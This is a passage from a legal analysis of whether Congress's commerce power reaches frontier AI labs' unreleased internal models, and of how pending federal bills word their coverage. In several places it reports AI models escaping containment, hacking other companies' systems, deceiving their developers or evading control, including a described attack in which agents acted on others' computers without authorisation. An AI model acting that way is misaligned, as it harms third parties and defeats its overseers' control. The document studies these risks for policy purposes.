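Federal law forbids people to distil spirits at home, even for their own use, and offenders face up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. In April 2026, federal appeals courts decided two challenges to the ban. The Hobby Distillers Association and its members brought one in Texas, and John Ream, who wanted to make whiskey for himself and his wife, brought the other in Ohio.

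The Texas trial court struck down the ban in July 2024 on every ground the challengers raised, including the Commerce Clause (Husch Blackwell, *Home Distilling in the United States*). The Fifth Circuit affirmed on 10 April 2026, but only because it found that the ban exceeded the taxing power and the Necessary and Proper Clause. It did not consider the Commerce Clause (Somin 2026, *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*), so the appeal did not produce the ruling that a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog had said could be one of the most consequential modern appellate rulings on the clause.

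Eleven days later, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same ban in Ream's case as a "necessary and proper" way to collect taxes on alcohol, as Bloomberg Law's *Tax Code's Home Distilling Ban Is Lawful, Appeals Court Says* (2026) reported. The government had also defended the ban under the commerce power, relying on *Raich*. The Buckeye Institute's *Supplemental Brief in Ream v. U.S. Department of Treasury* (2026) had argued that neither power supported the ban. The court decided the case on the tax argument.

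Both losing sides petitioned the Supreme Court. Ream's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Alt, Grossman and Shapiro, 2026) asked it to overrule *Raich*, or at least to hold that the commerce power does not extend to local, noncommercial conduct. The government's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) asked only about the taxing power. On 19 October 2026 the Court agreed to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, as the Justice Department had preferred (Kunzelman, *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban*, 2026). The question in that case is whether the ban is necessary and proper to carry out the taxing power (EconoTimes, *Supreme Court Takes Up Home Distilling Ban in Tax Power Dispute*, 2026).

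*Raich* is therefore not directly at stake, but the ruling could still weaken it. The justices will have to say how closely a "necessary and proper" law must fit the power it serves, and Scalia's account of the commerce power uses the same clause. If they require a close fit, it could be harder to defend a rule for internal AI models as a necessary part of a wider scheme.

#### Companies that must name their owners

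The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, requires many companies to tell the Treasury who ultimately owns or controls them. National Small Business United, a trade association, argued that Congress can't regulate a company merely because someone has registered it under state law. A federal trial court in Alabama agreed in March 2024. It noted that the Act's reporting duty had no jurisdictional element, so it could apply to a company even if the company did no interstate business.

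The Eleventh Circuit reversed in December 2025 and upheld the Act as a regulation of economic activity with substantial effects on interstate commerce. By then the ruling mattered less in practice, because in March 2025 the Treasury had exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting. That exemption was the executive branch's choice about the Act's scope and did not depend on the court's view of Congress's power.

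This is the closest parallel to a disclosure rule for Lab B, a company that has owners and spends money but has no sales. The appeal ruling suggests that Congress can require such a company to disclose information. Lab B would also find it harder than the small businesses did to argue that it was inactive, because it runs one of the largest computing projects in its state.

### Whether AI research is economic activity

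Lab B pays engineers, rents or builds data centres and buys chips, most of which come from abroad. This seems clearly to be economic activity. The Supreme Court has relied on similar facts. In *Lopez*, it cited with approval an earlier decision that allowed Congress to ban racial discrimination in restaurants that used substantial supplies from other states.

But a school also pays its staff and buys supplies. The dissenters in *Lopez* suggested that schools could fall on the commercial side of the line, and the majority answered that any activity can look commercial if described generally enough. The Fifth Circuit made much the same point about the Texas caves. Spending on wages and chips helps show that Lab B's research has large economic effects, but the government still has to connect those effects to the particular conduct the law regulates.

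A rule about training frontier models is easy to connect to economic activity. Training is production in the ordinary sense, because it turns labour, electricity and computing into an asset that someone could sell. Using a model for automated AI research is also production, because it results in new models. If growing six plants for personal use was economic activity in *Raich*, it is hard to see how a training run of more than 10^26 operations would not be.

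The word "commodities" in the definition the Court used doesn't seem to pose a large problem. Unlike wheat and marijuana, an unreleased model is not fungible, because no other lab has exactly the same one. But customers switch between AI models, so a new model would compete with those already on sale. Both of Jackson's arguments about wheat also apply. Lab B could put its model on the market quickly if it changed its mind, and in the meantime it uses the model for work that it would otherwise pay to have another company's model do.

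In some respects AI is an easier case than wheat. The government had to add up the effects of thousands of farms to find a substantial effect, but a single frontier lab may be large enough to affect the markets for chips, electricity and AI researchers, so the small number of labs is not much of an obstacle.

#### Lab A

Lab A uses its internal model to write code for the products it sells and to help design their successors. In legal terms, the model is part of the company's means of production. The Supreme Court once held that manufacturing came before commerce and was not part of it, but it abandoned that approach in the late 1930s and has since upheld federal rules on labour relations in the steel industry, factory wages and surface coal mining. A rule on how Lab A uses its strongest model looks like an ordinary rule of this kind, and a Commerce Clause challenge to it would very probably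 fail.

The answer could differ for a rule about an individual's conduct. If Congress made it a federal crime for anyone at a lab to use an internal model to harass a former partner, the crime would resemble the violence in *Morrison*, and its taking place at a technology company would not make it economic. Congress would have a better case for requiring the company to control who can use the model and to keep logs, because that would regulate how a business runs its equipment.

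#### Lab B

Lab B probably comes within the commerce power as well, for the reasons above. It lacks Lab A's strongest link to commerce, since no product reaches customers, but its investors presumably expect the research to be worth money eventually. Congress can regulate before the first sale. Filburn owed his penalty before he had sold any of the excess wheat, and the Court was willing to assume that he never would.

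A federal statute would be most vulnerable if it made it a crime to possess an unreleased frontier model but did not otherwise regulate AI. Lab B could compare it to the gun ban in *Lopez*. The government would reply that federal law already bans possession of biological weapons, nuclear material and certain plastic explosives, and that *Raich* lists these bans as examples of a common way to regulate commerce in a product. I would not expect Lab B to win, but the statute would invite a serious challenge that a broader one could avoid.

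Congress could further reduce the constitutional risk with a jurisdictional element, such as limiting the law to models trained on chips that had moved in interstate or foreign commerce. This would barely narrow the law's scope, because nearly all models are trained on such chips. Lower courts have upheld the ban on gun possession by people with felony convictions on the similar basis that the gun had once crossed a state line.

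#### Lab C

Non-profit status doesn't put an organisation outside commerce. The leading case, *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), concerned a non-profit summer camp in Maine that drew about 95% of its campers from other states. Maine's property tax exemption for charities largely excluded those that mainly served non-residents. The Court struck down the exclusion under the dormant Commerce Clause and saw no good reason to treat the camp differently from a for-profit business. It noted that federal laws passed under the commerce power already applied to non-profits.

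The camp did charge its customers, though, and Lab C has none, so *Camps Newfound* addresses the lack of profit but not the lack of a sale. *Raich* largely addresses the lack of a sale, because Raich's caregivers gave her marijuana for free and the Court still upheld the ban. If Congress passed a general law on frontier models, Lab C would be asking for the same sort of exemption as Raich and Monson, and would probably lose.

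Lab C has a stronger case if the law specifically targets academic research. In *Lopez*, the Supreme Court was concerned about federal control of education and other areas that states have traditionally governed. A federal rule on what university researchers may study, with no connection to a wider AI market, would raise that concern more than a rule covering every training run above a certain size, even if Lab C did the same work in both cases.

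### The White House's description of AI development

The White House's recommendations for federal AI legislation, published on 20 March 2026, describe AI development as an "inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications", according to *Constitutional Collision* (2026), an article from the US law firm MBHB. The administration uses this description to argue that states should have less freedom to regulate the development of AI than its use. If courts accepted the description, it would also support federal power over internal models, because building a model is development whether or not the model is sold.

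The document's statement about interstate commerce carries little legal weight by itself, because the document is a proposal to Congress and courts make the final decision about what affects interstate commerce. If Congress adopted the statement as a finding and supported it with evidence, a court would take it into account. *Morrison* shows that such a finding might still not be decisive, although AI development is much easier to classify as economic activity than violent crime is.

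MBHB offers one reason to think Congress has the power. People who interact with an AI model may send data to and from servers, which uses bandwidth and electricity, and both have legal interstate markets. This argument is too broad, because a student who charges a phone at school also uses electricity. It is persuasive only if it also relies on the scale of frontier training, because otherwise it would give Congress power over almost everything people do.

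Frazier (2025), a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, makes a more specific argument in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. A training run can take several months and is very expensive, so a lab can't train a separate model for each of the fifty states. Any state that changes how the lab trains its model therefore changes the model everyone else gets. Frazier concludes that frontier AI development is a national matter and that states should deal with local uses.

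That works well for Lab A's public models. It is less convincing for Lab B, which shares its model with no one, and for any internal system that Lab A never turns into a product. Frazier also relies on risks to national security, such as AI help with biological weapons. Those risks don't depend on a sale, but they are not obviously about commerce, and under *Lopez* serious danger alone doesn't create a federal power.

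### When the model gets out of the lab

Once an internal model has broken into a company's computers across a state or national border, the legal question is easier than in most of the cases above. Federal appeals courts have treated the internet as a channel or instrumentality of interstate commerce, so Congress can protect it under the first two categories of its commerce power. Congress doesn't need to show that the lab's research was economic, and it doesn't matter which of the three labs built the model.

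A rule to prevent the escape is harder to justify, but the second category helps here too. The Supreme Court said in *Lopez* that Congress may protect instrumentalities of interstate commerce "even though the threat may come only from intrastate activities". One of its examples was *Southern Railway v. United States* (1911). The Court upheld federal safety equipment rules for railway vehicles used in intrastate commerce in that case, because a badly equipped local car on a shared line could endanger interstate trains.

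A lab connected to the internet is in a similar position to the owner of that car. To protect other people's computers, Congress could require the lab to restrict the model's network access, monitor what its agents do and have a way to stop them. The lab might object that this argument has no limit, because every home computer is connected to the internet too. But the railway case did not give Congress power over everything that happens near a track, and a rule for systems that can break into well-defended networks would be much more closely connected to the danger than a rule for home computers in general.

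The argument gets weaker if the lab keeps the model on computers with no outside connection, because the model is then less of a threat to the network. The government might have to return to the substantial effects test. A law could narrow this gap by requiring a lab either to isolate its model or to follow the containment rules. Such a law would not help much against an employee who walked out with the weights, and a rule against that would have to rest on the production and potential sale of the model.

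### The case against federal reach

A lawyer for Lab B could begin by pointing out that the lab runs software on its own machines, in one state, for its own purposes. In his dissent in *Gonzales v. Raich*, Thomas argued that "commerce" originally referred to activities such as buying and selling, and that Congress may regulate goods and services trafficked across state lines. Lab B's research is not buying or selling, nor is it a good or service trafficked across state lines. The Cato Institute's *Ream v. U.S. Department of Treasury* makes a similar historical argument about home distilling and criticises *Wickard* for departing from the original meaning.

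A lawyer challenging a frontier AI law wouldn't have to ask the Court to overrule anything, at least at first. The laws in *Wickard* and *Raich* controlled the supply of a commodity, while a frontier AI law is meant to prevent accidents, attacks and loss of control. To connect that purpose to commerce, the government would have to argue that an unsafe experiment might produce a dangerous model, that the model might escape or fall into the wrong hands, and that the damage would harm the national economy. This sounds much like the argument about guns, crime and insurance that failed in *Lopez*.

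*Lopez* requires that some activity remain outside the commerce power. If Congress can regulate research because it may lead to valuable products, it can presumably also regulate a university chemistry course or a teenager's programming project. The lawyer could argue that the power should not reach private research that is done in a single state and that nobody sells. Alt and colleagues argue that the Court's later decisions have already confined *Raich* to laws that regulate an interstate market and would fail unless they also controlled local activity.

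The best reply is that Congress can regulate economic activity for non-economic reasons. Congress banned racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants for moral reasons, and the Court upheld those bans under the commerce power. The long chain of inferences was a problem in *Lopez* because possessing a gun was not economic activity. To regulate frontier training, the government can point to the production of a valuable asset and to its effects on the markets for chips, labour and AI services, without proving that a catastrophe would follow.

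Even the narrower reading of *Raich* gives the government an argument. If safety duties applied only to models on sale, a developer could avoid them by keeping its strongest model for itself and using it to build the next one. It would save the cost of compliance and gain an advantage over competitors that released their models. Congress could reasonably see this as a gap in its regulation of the AI market, and the competitive reasons for keeping models internal suggest that developers would exploit it.

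A threshold of 10^26 operations excludes the chemistry course and the teenager, but a court would still want a limiting principle. The government could say that it is regulating large-scale production that affects interstate markets, and not the ideas people study or the programs they write for themselves. Under current law, this argument seems clearly stronger for Lab A and probably strong enough for Lab B. For Lab C, much depends on whether the law is a general one.

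Current law may not last. The Manhattan Institute also filed a brief asking the Court to overturn or narrow *Raich*, and someone will presumably raise the question again after the distilling case. If a majority adopted Thomas's view, most rules on internal use would lose their basis in the commerce power. Congress could still ban the interstate sale of models built unsafely, which would put pressure on Lab A but not on Lab B or Lab C. To reach those two, it could attach safety conditions to their purchases of advanced chips across state or national borders, which are commerce even under the narrowest definition.

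## How federal bills word their coverage, and what the wording leaves out

The Commerce Clause very probably lets Congress regulate Lab A, and probably Lab B as well. Whether a particular law covers them depends on its wording, and Congress often writes laws that use less than its full power. Sometimes it does this on purpose, and sometimes drafters borrow a phrase from an older statute that courts read more narrowly than the drafters expected.

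Congress had not passed any of its frontier AI bills by early December 2026, so their sponsors could still change the wording. The most detailed bill might not cover Lab B because of a phrase about commerce. Even if it did, an unrelated revenue test would exclude most of what Lab B does.

### What the commerce phrases mean

"Affecting commerce" is the broadest of the usual phrases. When Congress uses it, courts generally assume it meant to regulate as far as the Constitution allows, so the substantial effects test applies. "In commerce" and "engaged in commerce" are narrower and cover only people and activities that are themselves part of trade across state or national borders. "Used in commerce" is harder to classify, because courts have given the word "used" a meaning of its own.

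In *Gulf Oil v. Copp Paving* (1974), the Supreme Court explained the narrow phrase "in commerce". The case concerned asphalt mixture for surfacing roads, which is heavy and has to arrive hot, so plants sell it only to nearby customers. A California paving company accused several oil companies of breaking antitrust laws that applied to dealings "in commerce". It argued that sales of the asphalt were automatically in commerce because some of it went into interstate highways. The Court rejected this argument because it had no natural limit. "In commerce" meant the flow of interstate trade, from the "generation of goods and services for interstate markets" to their delivery to the consumer, and local asphalt sales were not part of that flow.

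A year later, in *United States v. American Building Maintenance Industries*, the Court read "engaged in commerce" the same way. It held that a federal merger law did not cover the purchase of two cleaning firms in southern California, because they worked locally and bought their supplies from local distributors. Some of their customers traded nationwide, but that made no difference. Congress had the power to regulate the merger but hadn't used it. In 1980, Congress closed the gap by adding a reference to activities "affecting commerce".

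*Jones v. United States* (2000) is the leading case on the word "used". Dewey Jones threw a petrol bomb into his cousin's house in Fort Wayne, Indiana. Federal law makes it a crime to burn a building used in interstate commerce "or in any activity affecting" that commerce, which sounds broad. Prosecutors argued that the cousin used the house to get a mortgage from an Oklahoma lender, insurance from a Wisconsin company, and natural gas from outside Indiana.

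The Court unanimously held that none of this counted. Property is "used" in commerce only if someone actively employs it for commercial purposes, and a "passive, passing, or past" connection isn't enough. A broader reading would have brought almost every building in the country under the federal arson law, and the Court wanted to avoid the constitutional doubts that *Lopez* had raised about laws of that breadth. In 1985, it had held that the law did apply to a landlord who tried to burn down a building he rented out, because renting is a commercial activity.

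The Supreme Court compared the breadth of these phrases in *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001). Saint Clair Adams, who sold electronics in a California shop, wanted to sue his employer despite agreeing to arbitration when he applied for the job. The Federal Arbitration Act enforces such agreements in contracts "involving commerce", but it exempts railway employees, seamen and other workers "engaged in" interstate or foreign commerce. The Court held, five to four, that "involving", like "affecting", reaches as far as Congress's commerce power, while "engaged in" covered only transport workers.

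Adams had also argued that the exemption should be read broadly because Congress wrote it in 1925, when courts thought the commerce power was much smaller. In his view, "engaged in commerce" then meant everything Congress could regulate. The Court declined to let the meaning of old statutes shift with its own view of the Constitution. A lab could similarly argue that "in commerce" in a modern law doesn't expand just because Congress could have written something broader.

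Broad wording has the opposite effect, as *Taylor v. United States* (2016) shows. David Taylor belonged to a Virginia gang that robbed drug dealers, and two of its raids yielded little more than jewellery, $40, mobile phones and a marijuana cigarette. Prosecutors charged him under the Hobbs Act, which punishes robberies that affect commerce "in any way or degree" and defines commerce to include all commerce over which the United States has jurisdiction. The trial judge did not let Taylor argue that the dealers sold only marijuana grown in Virginia. The Supreme Court upheld his convictions 7–1. *Raich* had already held that Congress can regulate the local marijuana trade, so prosecutors did not have to trace any drugs across a state line.

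An AI law that used the Hobbs Act's wording would cover roughly the conduct that *Raich* allows Congress to regulate. But the bill Congress has worked on most closely uses narrower wording.

### The FRONTIER Act, definition by definition

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising a broader draft from June. In their announcement, carried by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but adds that it still has flaws.

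#### The model

The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model above the same 10^26 threshold that SB 53 uses, but a foundation model must also be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". "Commerce" is not among the bill's 22 defined terms, so a court would have to rely on case law to interpret it.

A lab that keeps its model to itself has not made it available, so coverage depends on the words "used in". Those words very likely cover Lab A, which uses its strongest model to write code for products it sells across the country. This looks like the "generation of goods and services for interstate markets" that the Court described in *Copp Paving*. It is also active employment for a commercial purpose, as *Jones* requires.

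Lab B has a better argument. Its chips came from abroad and its investors may live in other states, but those links resemble the gas, mortgage and insurance in *Jones*. The model itself is used for research that stays in one state. The government could answer that a model, unlike a family home, is the main working asset of a business that hopes to become valuable. That answer would be strong if the bill covered models used in activities *affecting* commerce. But the bill requires the government to show a use *in* commerce, and Lab B has no interstate market to produce for. The case could go either way, even though Congress probably has the power to cover Lab B.

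Few labs are as self-contained as Lab B. If its engineers logged in from Oregon to a data centre in Texas, their instructions and the model's answers would cross state lines, and the government could argue that this traffic counts as use in interstate commerce. Whether the law covers a lab might therefore depend on where it rents computers, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is.

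Lab C's position is weaker than Lab B's in that universities often collaborate across state lines, which might supply the interstate link. But the test in *Jones* concerns *commercial* purposes, and Lab C can say that it has none, which makes its position stronger on that point.

Read literally, the definition also excludes a model that is still in training. Nobody has used it commercially, so it is not yet a foundation model and therefore not yet a frontier model. Elsewhere, however, the bill covers any developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which makes sense only if an unfinished model can count as one. A court would probably try to give those words some effect. Still, if thieves copied the weights a week before the lab first used the model, the lab could argue that it had no duty to report the theft.

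#### The developer

A frontier developer must be "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce". This describes the whole organisation and is easier to satisfy, because a lab that orders chips from another country takes part directly in foreign commerce. A lab that rented everything from a data centre in its own state could compare itself to the cleaning firms in *American Building Maintenance*, but only if it had no other dealings across a border, which is hard to imagine for an organisation that trains frontier models.

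#### Deployment and internal use

The bill defines "deploy" much as SB 53 does, as giving a third party access, but adds the words "in interstate or foreign commerce". Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model.

The definition of a "substantial modification" has the same limit, because it refers to a significant change in how a model "is deployed". Suppose Lab A gives an internal model permission to change the code that trains its successor. This may be the riskiest change the lab makes all year, but it doesn't seem to be a substantial modification, because no outsider has gained access.

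The bill does, however, address internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether to use a model internally. They must also send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The very largest must hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess them, including their internal use, at least every six months. Anyone who reports a serious incident must say whether it involved internal use.

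According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could also order any frontier developer to suspend or restrict its internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

These duties cover only catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not mention automated AI research, so a lab whose models doubled the pace of its research would have to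 report that only if it also saw a risk of such an incident. Most harm to customers' privacy would also fall outside the definition, and secret misuse of an internal model by the lab's owners often would.

The incident reporting rules go further, requiring developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and some kinds of deception by a model against its developer. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four triggers do not require any harm. The deadline is 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the Hugging Face attack would probably qualify, because OpenAI's agents took actions on other people's computers that the company had not authorised.

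Reporting an escape is different from preventing one. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's original sponsors, was pushing for new language on containing models because of that attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

### Why a lab with no revenue escapes most of the duties

Most of the duties on internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer". To qualify, a developer and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in gross revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The very large category requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

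Suppose Lab B has spent $2 billion of its investors' money over the past three years and earned nothing. Suppose also that it has lost the argument about commerce, so its model is a frontier model and the lab is a frontier developer. It has spent twice the amount required for the large category, but it isn't a large developer because it has no revenue.

Lab B must still report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order against it. The lab must produce a transparency report only if it releases a model, which it doesn't plan to do. It does not have to write a safety framework, hire an auditor, register with the government, disclose its owners or submit summaries of the risks from internal use.

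The emergency power is of limited use because the Secretary must first know that Lab B has a dangerous model. Without registration or regular reports, the government might learn this only from a whistleblower, or from an incident report after something has gone wrong.

Deleting every reference to commerce from the bill would not change this result. Even if Lab B spent $12 billion, it would pass the spending test for the very large category but would still fall outside both categories if it sold nothing.

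Covering Lab B would require a lower revenue threshold, which only Congress could enact. The bill requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the thresholds at least every two years so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but it authorises the Under Secretary only to increase them.

#### What counts as revenue

The bill does not define "gross revenues". Non-profits usually report donations as revenue, but money from investors is not normally revenue. If a court followed ordinary accounting practice, a charity with $2 billion in donations could count as a large developer while a start-up with $2 billion in venture capital did not. Lab C, which has no commercial purpose, might therefore owe more duties than Lab B.

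The bill also leaves open whether interest counts as revenue. If Lab B kept $1 billion in the bank at 4%, it would earn $40 million a year and pass $50 million well within the 36 months. Companies without a banking business usually report interest separately from revenue, so Lab B could reasonably argue that its interest doesn't count.

Lab B might also have a wealthy parent company, whose revenue would count if the parent were an affiliate. Statutes commonly define affiliates to include companies linked by direct or indirect control, but the FRONTIER Act refers only to control "through an intermediary", which literally excludes a parent that owns Lab B directly. A court would probably try to avoid that reading because it makes little sense, but the drafters could remove the doubt with two or three words.

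#### Whether the test is worth keeping

A revenue test normally protects small businesses from paperwork they can't afford. The spending test already does this, because an organisation that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford to write a safety plan. Adding a revenue test mainly excludes well-funded labs that don't sell anything.

The sponsors had already lowered the revenue threshold. Their June draft of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), the larger package from which the FRONTIER Act came, set it at more than $500 million, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The lower figure would cover a company soon after it started selling, but it makes no difference to a company that never sells.

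Lab B roughly resembles a real company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which began in 2024 with a plan to build superintelligence before selling anything else. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions its $32 billion valuation and its website of about 320 words. SSI would stay out of the large category as long as its revenue was too low, however much it spent on training.

### The November revision

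Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The clearest change is that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI.

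The revision has less formal support than the July bill. Obernolte, who led that bill, is not sponsoring the new one, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The revision would set up an evaluation system in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress. Their comparison focuses on the government's powers over labs and does not discuss the revenue test, which determines how much of the bill would apply to Lab B.

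### The competing bills

#### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody could deploy such a system "in interstate or foreign commerce" without complying, and violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the programme as testing before a model reaches the market.

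The bill also requires developers to take part in the programme and give the department what it requests, including code, training data and weights. In principle, the department might use this to ask about an unreleased model, but it would first have to know that the model exists. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* calls the bill a great first step but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a lab uses a system internally. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence.

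The omission is odd because the bill addresses the possibility of superintelligence. The programme would study whether AI systems could escape human control and would develop options for the government, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki. The department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. Congress could therefore consider nationalising the AI industry without anyone having been required to disclose its most advanced models.

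#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. Hashim and colleagues call the Act the strongest of the three main bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal deployment and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. A developer could therefore be liable if its internal model broke into another company's computers, even if it had never sold the model.

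It is also the only one of the three that directly addresses automated AI research. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources used to develop new models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

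A limit of this kind would be hard to administer. CAISI would need a measure of capability that the lab could not easily game, and METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic varied widely with the choice of benchmarks. A limit on computing power would be easier to check but would miss improvements from better methods. A rule that people must approve certain decisions might be simpler to enforce than either, as long as those people had time to understand what they were approving.

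The sponsors don't all describe the bill in terms of internal use. Maloy said companies should show that they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use", which is how people traditionally think about products. Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A rule would have to apply before release to help with such breakouts.

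The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research that Claude led rose steeply in six months.

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Its licensing system would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. As in the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would do the evaluations.

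Requiring a licence for release gives the government strong control over Lab A's products. But if release is the only event that requires approval, Lab A could use an unlicensed model to build the next one, and Lab B might never need a licence. The bill's separate power to block dangerous models may fill some of this gap, if it covers models used only internally.

#### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model's "release or use", but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model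 evading its developer's controls.

The words "or use" could let the government stop a model that had never left the lab. Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would periodically assess each lab and its frontier models, and would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. But the list of risks, like the FRONTIER Act's, would not make a rapid acceleration in automated AI research a reason to intervene by itself, even if the acceleration made the listed dangers more likely later.

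Anthropic confirmed that the draft was real and said it reflected proposals the company had advocated since June. Like its competitors, Anthropic has an interest in how Congress regulates its internal models, which is a reason to read the draft's definitions closely but does not make them wrong.

#### Bans and kill switches

Some proposals would regulate what a lab builds, whether or not the lab releases it. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Representative Ro Khanna planned a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

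These proposals would have to define the self-improvement they ban. When people and models share the work of building the next system, self-improvement is a matter of degree, so a ban needs to set a limit on how much of that work a model may do. A definition based on a lab's stated aims would be easy to avoid, while one based on who writes the code might already cover most leading labs.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has a more modest aim. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The requirement is useful for an internal model only if it applies before release and the model cannot interfere with the switch.

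#### The bills side by side

The table covers the five main proposals as of early December 2026. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues do not cover.

| Proposal | Commerce wording | What triggers the duties | Internal use | Automated AI research | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Model "made available or used in" commerce; developer "operating in" commerce | Starting to train a frontier model; revenue and spending for most duties; release for transparency reports | Risk summaries and safety frameworks for large developers; incident reports and emergency orders for all | No specific duty | H.R. 9925, introduced July 2026; Trahan announced a revision in November |
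| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bars deployment "in" commerce without compliance | Deployment; requests from the Department of Energy | No duty to disclose before internal use | Government study of superintelligence | S. 2938, introduced 2025 |
| SAFE AI Act | — | Internal deployment or release | Government testing beforehand | Possible limits on pace; required human oversight | Discussion draft |
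| MONITOR Act | — | Release, which needs a licence | — | No direct limit | Announced December 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | — | Periodic evaluations; imminent risk for a government block | Government could block "use" | Not a listed risk | Shown privately to lawmakers |

None of these bills was close to becoming law in the autumn. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a Senate vote on their bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for a vote.

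### Wording that would cover an unsold model

Changing "in interstate or foreign commerce" to "in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce" in the FRONTIER Act would help, but it might not be enough. The arson law in *Jones* already contained "affecting", and the Court still read the law narrowly because of the word "used". A drafter who wants to cover Lab B should therefore add "developed" to the definition, so that the government can rely on the model's training as well as its later use. This would also remove the doubt about models still in training.

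Another option is to limit the law to models trained on chips that have crossed a state or national border. The government would then not have to prove anything about the purpose of the lab's research, including whether the lab planned to sell the result. Some judges may dislike a link to commerce that is so easy to satisfy, especially if the Supreme Court narrows *Raich*. A drafter could guard against that by listing the model's effects on commerce as an alternative link, which the government could still rely on if a court rejected the one based on chips.

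The revenue test needs a separate amendment. Congress could delete it and keep the $1 billion spending test, which would make Lab B a large developer in the worked example. Changing "both" to "either" would also cover Lab B, but it would bring in companies that have trained a frontier model and have substantial revenue but spend comparatively little on AI. Both changes would cover Lab C if it spent enough. If Congress wanted to exempt universities, it could do so explicitly instead of relying on how they account for donations.

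## State laws that already cover internal use

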